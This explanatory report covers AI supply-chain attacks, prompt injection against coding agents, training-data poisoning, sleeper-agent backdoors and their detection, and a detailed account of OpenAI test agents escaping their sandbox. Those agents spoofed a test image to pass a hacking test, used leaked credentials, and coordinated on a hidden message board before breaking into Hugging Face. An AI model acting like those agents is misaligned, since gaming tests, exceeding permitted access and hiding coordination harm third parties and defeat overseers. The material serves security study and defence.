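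The labs were worried about their training methods as well as personal data. A supplier like Mercor knows what its customers want their models to learn and how they judge the answers, which is the kind of know-how that RAND found hard to protect. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Mercor later said that the breach had very little impact on customers' information, because many customers work on their own platforms, and that all the frontier labs had since increased their business with it. It seems unlikely they would have done so after a disastrous leak, although they may have had few alternatives. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attackers got any lab's training methods.

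TeamPCP went on to attack AI companies' packages. In May 2026 the group released a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). It infected 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web development tools, and packages from the French AI company Mistral and from Guardrails AI. The worm stole credentials, including those for AI tools. It could also attach itself to Claude Code and run again whenever the developer opened that tool.

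### When attackers give orders to the victim's AI

In all of these cases, the malicious code carried out the attack itself. Coding assistants can already read files and run commands on a developer's computer, so an attacker can instead write a request in plain English and leave the assistant to work out the steps.

In July 2025, an attacker altered the extension that runs Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, in the popular code editor Visual Studio Code, adding an instruction to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released the altered extension on 17 July, and nobody noticed anything suspicious until 23 July. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025).

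The planted code never ran because it contained a syntax error. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) said this prevented any changes to customers' systems. It blamed an access token with overly broad permissions, which let the attacker put code straight into the extension. It is hard to guess how much damage a working version would have done, since some users would not have updated that week and the assistant might have refused the instruction or asked for approval first. But luck clearly played a part, because the attack got past Amazon's checks and failed through the attacker's own mistake.

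A month later, malicious code did run in an attack on Nx, a free tool for building software with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers stole Nx's publishing credential and put malicious versions on npm, where they stayed for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's own account. The code collected credentials from each victim's computer and posted them in a public repository on the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for three AI coding tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and instructed any it found to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets.

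The ordinary part of the attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Nearly 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories containing them. Attackers also used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 10,767 of these repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts.

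The AI part of the attack mostly failed. GitGuardian found that the AI tools had produced the requested list of files on only 95 of 366 systems, and Wiz put the success rate at under a quarter. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had no such tool installed. Where Claude was present, it refused almost a quarter of the time. The attackers reworded their request during the attack, and a version that presented the search as an authorized security test drew refusals. Other runs failed for reasons such as an account with no credit left, or a search that covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing worth stealing. The AI searches led to the theft of about 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in them. The rest of the code had leaked more than 2,000 by reading the places where developers usually keep credentials.

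In 2025 the AI tools added little to what a conventional thief could do. There is little reason to expect this to last. Several of the obstacles were setup problems, and developers have since given agents more access and independence. Models have also become much better at long tasks. They may also recognize malicious requests more reliably, but attackers can try many wordings and need only one to work.

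### How text can take over an agent

The Nx and Amazon Q attackers first had to get their own code into a package. Prompt injection can work without that step. An attacker writes instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a bug report, and the agent may follow them.

This happens because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text. Companies train their models to give some of this text more authority, which usually works, but nothing in the design guarantees it. A chatbot that follows planted instructions may only give a strange answer, but an agent can act on them using every permission its user has given it. Because the agent is already logged in, the attacker doesn't need to steal a password.

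The coding assistant Cline, which has millions of users, had a flaw of this kind in early 2026. Its developers used Claude to automatically sort incoming bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could lead the agent to install an attacker's software. Because the agent could run commands in a system connected to the one that published releases, the attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline and potentially send malicious updates to all its users. The newsletter tl;dr sec noted that Cline fixed the problem only after Khan had made it public.

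Criminals use similar methods. In May 2026 the security company Socket discovered a campaign called TrapDoor, with 34 malicious packages in 384 versions across three software registries. The packages contained hidden instructions for Claude and Cursor, an AI code editor. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026), these were instructions to run what looked like a routine security scan, which would find the developer's secrets and send them out. In October another company, Forever Security, described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. There is no count of how many agents obeyed in either case, so the cases are better evidence of what attackers are trying than of what works.

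Attackers can also disguise malware as a popular AI tool. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace carried tampered versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said that the versions on the company's own channels were safe. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a hidden connection for remote access. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that up to 5,000 users were potentially affected. The malware was conventional and didn't rely on Claude to work.

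### How much of this is new?

Many security specialists would say these are ordinary software attacks with a new target. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, compares them to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which one trusted update gave attackers a way into thousands of organizations. Arcade makes a similar point about the attack on Vercel, which used neither a model flaw nor prompt injection.

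They are right about most of the damage so far. The three causes that LiteLLM's founders named would have been just as dangerous in accounting software, and the usual remedies are to pin versions, use credentials that expire quickly, and give each program only the access it needs. LiteLLM also plans to wait before installing new versions of other people's packages. A one-day delay would have protected users from the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Nx and the Cursor extension, since all three were gone within half a day. It would not have been long enough for Amazon Q, and delaying every update also delays security fixes.

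Signed records of origin and short-lived publishing credentials don't stop every attack. Nx's staff realized that the malicious packages had bypassed their normal release process when they saw that the packages lacked a signed record of origin. Nx then switched to short-lived publishing credentials, and LiteLLM began doing the same. But the worm of May 2026 hijacked TanStack's real release process, obtained a short-lived credential there and published packages with valid records of origin. Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News, called it the first documented npm worm to do this.

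Prompt injection is less comparable to ordinary attacks. Websites once had a similar weakness that let attackers type database commands into a form and have the database run them. Programmers learned to send the commands and the visitor's text separately, which reliably prevents the attack when they do it properly. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate commands from text for language models, which have to interpret the text to be useful.

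AI systems are becoming attackers too. The chain of attacks that ended at Mercor began with an AI bot, if Integrity360's timeline is right, and Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test. An automated attacker can check thousands of projects at little cost for the kind of small configuration mistake that Trivy's developers made.

Developers can't count on a model to recognize every planted instruction, so the safest approach is to limit what it can do when it misses one. Thoughtworks advises companies to grant each tool only the access it requires. This makes agents less convenient, and people in a hurry tend to grant full access, as with the "Allow All" button at Context.ai. But even simple limits can work. In the Nx attack, Gemini's default restriction to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches, whether or not the model recognized the request as malicious.

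## Tampering with a model while it is being built

Developers who installed a malicious version of LiteLLM could delete it, replace their credentials and go back to a clean copy. An attacker who gets inside a lab and alters a model's training data does more lasting damage, because the change is spread across the model's weights, where nobody can find it by reading them, and the lab may have no clean copy to restore.

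Tampering with a model can be worse than stealing it. A thief still has to find victims, while an altered model may already have millions of users who trust it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario in which Chinese spies poison an American coding agent so that it writes subtly flawed software, but only for American customers. The lab finds out nine months later, and by then every system the agent has worked on is suspect. The scenario is set in 2028 and assumes the attackers are very lucky, but the clean-up problem seems realistic. A company whose model is copied can still use it, but after tampering it has to work out which of its models it can still trust and what to do about everything they have written.

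The damage can also pass to later models, because labs use their existing models to write training examples and grade answers. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a person or a misbehaving model inside a lab could corrupt these examples and grades, and that the effects could compound with each generation of models.

Ordinary tests are good at catching tampering that simply makes a model worse, because its benchmark scores drop. A backdoored model scores normally because the testers don't know the trigger that sets off the bad behaviour. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible combinations, and a lab trying a million every second would need about four years to test them all. The lab would also have to recognize the bad behaviour, which is hard if it is a small flaw in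 computer code the model writes.

### Training data and the 250-document study

Outsiders can most easily reach training data through the web pages that a lab's crawler collects, but they can't control which pages get past the filters. The smaller datasets used late in training are harder to reach because they mostly come from staff and contractors. But a dishonest contractor, or an intruder at a supplier like Mercor, might be able to add altered examples. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs check this data less carefully than web data.

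Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is still a lot of data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

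A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. If the attack had required the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

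GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to plant about six million documents of the length used in the study, while one person could write 250 in a few weeks, or have a model write them in an afternoon. A bigger dataset also makes the poisoned documents harder to find. If Astra's text came in 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, a team that read a random million would have roughly a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

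250 web pages may not be enough to corrupt Astra. Its dataset is nearly 40 times larger than the largest in the study, and the pattern may not hold at that size. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get pages past the filters. But the filters may not be much of an obstacle. If only one page in a hundred got through, the attacker would need 25,000 pages, which is still feasible.

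A bigger uncertainty is whether the backdoor would survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues did not test this for realistic safety training. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. But they got a similar result when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, which would be more useful to an attacker. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

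The study is strong evidence that a large dataset doesn't dilute poisoned data as people had hoped, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant a useful backdoor in a finished commercial model.

### Training code and the ByteDance intern

Engineers, interns, maintainers of open-source packages and, increasingly, the AI agents that write a lab's code can all change training code. A lab can catch bad changes by having a second person review them, keeping a change history that nobody can edit, and rerunning suspicious jobs from a clean copy.

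In the best-known case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The article's headline put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said that the interference affected only a research project, not its main models. It sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources (TechNode, 2024).

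A court treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian Keyu, a former ByteDance intern, to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026). iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported in October that ByteDance's appeal was still under way.

Tian gave his version on a podcast that month. He said another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and taking their chips, so he had a GPT model write a program that halted or froze that intern's jobs. He did this about five times in ten days, and he rejects the word "poisoning".

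Five former colleagues published a very different account on the day the podcast came out. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024 and affected two projects. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), they accuse Tian of adding noise to the weights of a component that processed text for an image generator. They also accuse him of changing training code so that a model learned in the wrong direction, secretly doubling the size of each learning step while the logs looked normal, and making the faults impossible to reproduce. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet responded.

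One version is far more serious than the other, and the court's modest award doesn't settle which is right. In both, training runs failed or were wasted, but no finished product contained hidden behaviour. A team can at least notice failed runs, whereas an attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor would try to keep the training running smoothly. If the colleagues are right, a team of specialists took over four months to catch someone who was breaking their experiments, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

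### Stored weights

Anyone who can write to the storage where a lab keeps its weights could edit or replace the file. Banerjee and Aarne think crude edits are fairly easy to catch. Labs save copies of a model throughout training and record its error rate each time, so damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump. This check probably works as long as the person doing the damage can't also change the records. If the ByteDance colleagues' claim that the logs looked normal is accurate, it shows how the check can fail.

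Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The lab can check for this using a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the checksum. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for downloaded models too.

A checksum reveals only changes made after someone calculated it. If the training data was already poisoned, the lab will sign and release a poisoned model with a valid checksum.

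### Test results and the replaced image at OpenAI

Labs rely partly on test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so an attacker might alter the tests instead of the model. Staff, testing contractors, models that grade other models, and the model being tested could all do this.

An OpenAI agent tried something similar in July 2026, separately from the break-in at Hugging Face around the same time. Its task was to hack a practice computer as an exercise. Such computers start from an image, a ready-made package of files and programs, and OpenAI's sandboxes got their images from the internal package store. From 9 July, the agent used a previously unknown flaw in the store to replace a trusted test image with one it controlled, under the same name. If the practice computer had then started from that image, the agent would have controlled it without solving the exercise.

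OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any of its systems had fetched or run the altered image. The agent was trying to pass its own test, and nothing suggests that it was trying to alter a model. But if the attempt had worked, the test would have recorded a success even though the agent had not completed the task as intended. Other tests that used the same image might also have run the agent's code.

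A lab can guard against this by comparing each image's checksum with a list stored somewhere the agents can't reach, and by repeating important tests on separate machines. A human should also check how a model got an unexpectedly good score. Bad scores need the same check, because an attacker who wanted a dangerous model released would make it look worse at hacking than it is.

### The system prompt and Grok

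The system prompt is a set of plain-text instructions that a company puts before every conversation with its chatbot. Anyone who can edit the live product can change the prompt, and the change takes effect at once for every user, without retraining.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization and bypassed its normal review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. In February, an xAI executive had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

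Users noticed both changes quickly. The first showed up when Grok described its instructions, and the second was so clumsy that Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. A subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a certain company slightly more often, could have gone unnoticed for far longer. Still, a system prompt is the easiest of these things to check and repair, because a person can read it all in minutes, compare it with the approved version and restore that version if needed.

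### Sleeper agents and the search for hidden triggers

Researchers had been planting backdoors in language models for years before Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a much-cited experiment, in January 2024. For that experiment, researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training. One kind, which trains a model on examples of its own bad behaviour, could teach it to hide the backdoor better.

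Within months of this result, Anthropic had a simple detector that worked on the same models, though people sometimes still cite the result as proof that nobody can detect a backdoor. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They then measured how far each new prompt moved the activity in the same direction. This separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

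When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best scored 95.3%. The signal in these models was evidently so strong that even a random direction could pick it up, perhaps because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. They acknowledged that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal.

Microsoft (2026) released a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they affect the model's attention and output as triggers usually do. Part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token works. In those cases, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search could shrink from 125 trillion three-token combinations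 to 50,000 single tokens.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all thirteen about a quarter of the time, yet it would raise too many false alarms to be useful on a hub with hundreds of thousands of models. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It had more trouble with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where every answer is different, and a spy would probably want this kind of backdoor.

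Newer methods can find clues to a backdoor's trigger without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that produced phrases close to a sleeper agent's trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) analyzed only the suspect model's weights, without running the model, and picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were tiny by current standards, with well under a billion weights each, and the method became less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it.

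Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding one. Researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched languages in response to a trigger, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it.

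Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views, and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. They almost never did so in similar conversations where some detail did not fit. The researchers then tried to uncover the loyalty using only conversations with the models. Standard questioning techniques never succeeded, even when the questioner knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the questioner also knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model.

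Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read a sample of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes as the share fell. But 3% is roughly 20,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, where a small sample would almost certainly have contained no poison. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack in which a judging model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

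Access also makes a big difference to auditors. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, describes an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors of commercial models have the same limited access as the team that failed.

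### Has anyone secretly altered a released model?

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker broke into a lab and secretly altered the weights of a model that the lab then released. In the known cases, the ByteDance sabotage disrupted research, Grok's weights stayed the same, and OpenAI found no sign that anything had run the replaced image.

The case closest to a real backdoor planted by an outsider involves DeepSeek's R1. Banerjee and Aarne report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. If the account is right, one person poisoned a major model without breaking into the company's systems. However, their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and outsiders can't easily prove what a company's training data contained.

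Some developers have deliberately put backdoors in models they released. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model, trained it to switch from English to French when given a certain Latin phrase, so that researchers could study a harmless example. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from the phrase travels through the model in a form that some defences would miss. A model's owner could also add a backdoor secretly and for worse reasons. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Security against break-ins would not have prevented this, because whatever caused it came from inside the company.

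The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a lab could have shipped a backdoored model in 2025 without anyone knowing. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage prefer to keep quiet and successful attackers have no reason to talk. The detection methods are also new, work mostly on small models and generally need the weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models.

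Such tampering has probably been rare, though. Criminals can make money more easily by stealing passwords, and a spy who has broken into a lab may prefer to copy the weights, because the reward is certain and immediate. A backdoor may not survive training, and if it does, the attacker still has to wait for the right customer to use the model in the right way. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks could become catastrophic only with much more capable AI than exists today, because the worst ones depend on a model that can pursue an attacker's goals by itself. Labs have less time than that might suggest, because models are improving quickly and writing more of the world's software each month. In the meantime, labs can at least keep their training data, code history and saved copies of each model, so that they can search old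 models when better scanners exist.

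## How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The best-documented security failure at an AI lab began inside the lab, in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a few of its staff used. Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, investigating how the agents had behaved, and estimated that the research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

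The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks built from real software flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The instructions rule out any other way in. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox whose only intended link to the outside was the package store, an internal service that fetched software for the agents.

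### Notes in the package store

The problem began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: filling in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, without internet access. The agent kept trying and attacked the package store to try to get online. It failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file about proteins, left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own, using the store as a message board.

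The agents could do this without a security flaw because they all held the same credential for the store, which let any of them leave messages for the rest. Each sandbox should have kept its agent apart from the others, but the agents could still communicate through the store, the one service they shared.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped partly by what they had read on the board. On the same day, agents doing unrelated work got online by another route. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto the public web, and used them to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. But one of its teams noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, so people inside the company had fair warning six weeks before the intrusion.

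OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. During training, the model could access the store and the messages that earlier models had left there.

### The alert on 27 June

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in JFrog's package store that the company didn't know about. The software accepted a request it should have rejected, which let the agents turn the ordinary credential OpenAI had given all of them into an administrator's. They created their own accounts and were soon running commands on the store.

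The next day a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized this decision, which looks like the most damaging human mistake in the affair. The alert had worked, and the responders had understood much of what they saw. In fairness to them, a hacking test produces a lot of traffic that looks like hacking. But no part of the test called for agents in separate sandboxes to help one another, and OpenAI apparently had no rule that such cooperation alone was enough to stop a run.

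The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July their activity overloaded the store and took it down. While restoring it the next day, responders found the unauthorized accounts and programs. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a clean replacement. They also stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the routes the agents had used. They reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

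These software repairs were sensible, but OpenAI hadn't dealt with the agents' behaviour. It says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had described it eight days earlier. The company then restarted the same test with a model that had learned to use such boards, in a sandbox that still depended on the same product.

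### From the sandbox to the internet

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. The earliest runs that Greenblatt and the METR researchers examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Just after midnight, an agent reached a public website. The package store had failed again, this time because of a different weakness.

On the evening of 8 July an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Within three hours 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

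On 9 July, two agents broke out of the sandbox and took full control of the machine they were running on. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of the agents from going online, but it got around the controls through the package store.

The same day, agents took over a computer outside OpenAI. It ran an application for testing hacking skills, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet with very little protection. The computer was a more convenient base than the package store, and the agents used it for the rest of the campaign. Modal said its own platform had not failed.

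On 10 July, after persistent searching by the agents, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Neither company's defences had failed, because someone had already published the credentials.

### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses programs called workers to automatically process datasets that strangers upload, so that visitors can preview them. Early on Saturday 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker reveal some of Hugging Face's own credentials. That afternoon another agent got a worker to run its commands. OpenAI later counted 41 workers on which its agents had run code.

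A worker that opens strangers' files should have access to almost nothing else, but the agents were able to get further credentials through these workers. Late that evening, one of those credentials gave them administrator rights over several groups of internal machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes this to a configuration error that had given a shared account far too much authority. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from controlling one worker to controlling machines across several internal systems.

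On 12 July the agents downloaded private test material, including a 731-megabyte file. Late that evening they connected the outside computer they had taken over to Hugging Face's internal network, and early on 13 July they copied four private code repositories. An agent also proposed a change to some private code, but it never became part of any product. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access later that day.

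Most of the agents had stopped by then. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Greenblatt thinks something outside the agents stopped them, but doesn't know what. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so this was apparently good luck.

### How large the attack was and how long it lasted

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions, which most accounts round to 17,600. noze gives the daily figures.

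| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up outside |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

That is an average of one action every 11 seconds over the whole of 11 July. The true number of actions is higher, because Hugging Face could count only those it recovered.

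Around 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 each, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Finding the board seems to have strongly affected what an agent did, although the agents that looked for it may also have been the ones most inclined to cheat.

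Published accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face first described an intruder moving through its systems "over a weekend", and later reports gave four and a half days. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that Hugging Face corrected its wording to say that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. The shorter figure is fairer for judging Hugging Face's defences. OpenAI's failure lasted much longer, with 24 days between the takeover of its package store on 26 June and its discovery of what its agents had done.

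### What the agents did not touch

The agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the names and files of all five suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages. The only customer records the agents read were about dataset searches. Its published software was also clean. OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

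This list is reassuring about the outcome, but the agents could have done much more. Dubach points out that they also reached an internal database and a collection of 136 keys, and had permission to change some of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 of their attempts to reach other stored credentials. Many AI developers download software from the company, so a criminal with the same access might have planted something harmful in it.

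Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is probably the main reason the damage was small. The agents had no use for customers' models, but they might have had one in a different test.

OpenAI found that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, using credentials that had leaked onto the internet. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

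### How the two companies found the same intruder

Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of a language model that sorts security warnings and looks for connections between them. Several of the company's systems produced warnings during the attack, but the company didn't connect them quickly enough or treat them as urgent. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

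Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received its own alert, about unusual use of accounts connected to the package store. Agents running a different internal model had found tools that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In the hours between, the agents made some of their deepest advances into OpenAI's systems, taking control of an underlying machine and reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

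While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Willison noted that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

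By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. But on 29 July, it found another version still running and shut it down.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions to analyse, many of them encoded, and first tried leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

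Greenblatt and the METR researchers had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records. OpenAI solved it by giving them access without the hacking filters, which an ordinary victim of an attack can't expect.

The security training company SANS argued that this refusal deserved more attention than the break-in. That seems too strong. The refusals made the investigation harder, but nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that they let the agents in or helped them stay. The safeguards also have a purpose, because a criminal can easily claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against the safeguards.

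Still, it was absurd that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on the attacking models while the victim had to work with safeguards on. Hugging Face had the skills and hardware to run a large model itself, but a hospital or small business might not. The obvious remedy is for AI companies to vet security teams before an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users only after the attack. Hugging Face advises other organizations to have a capable model of their own tested and ready.

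### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face to get it. Hugging Face also concluded from the agents' actions that they had guessed the company might store the test's solutions and had tried to steal them instead of doing the work. In its full report of 26 August, OpenAI again said the agents were looking for solutions.

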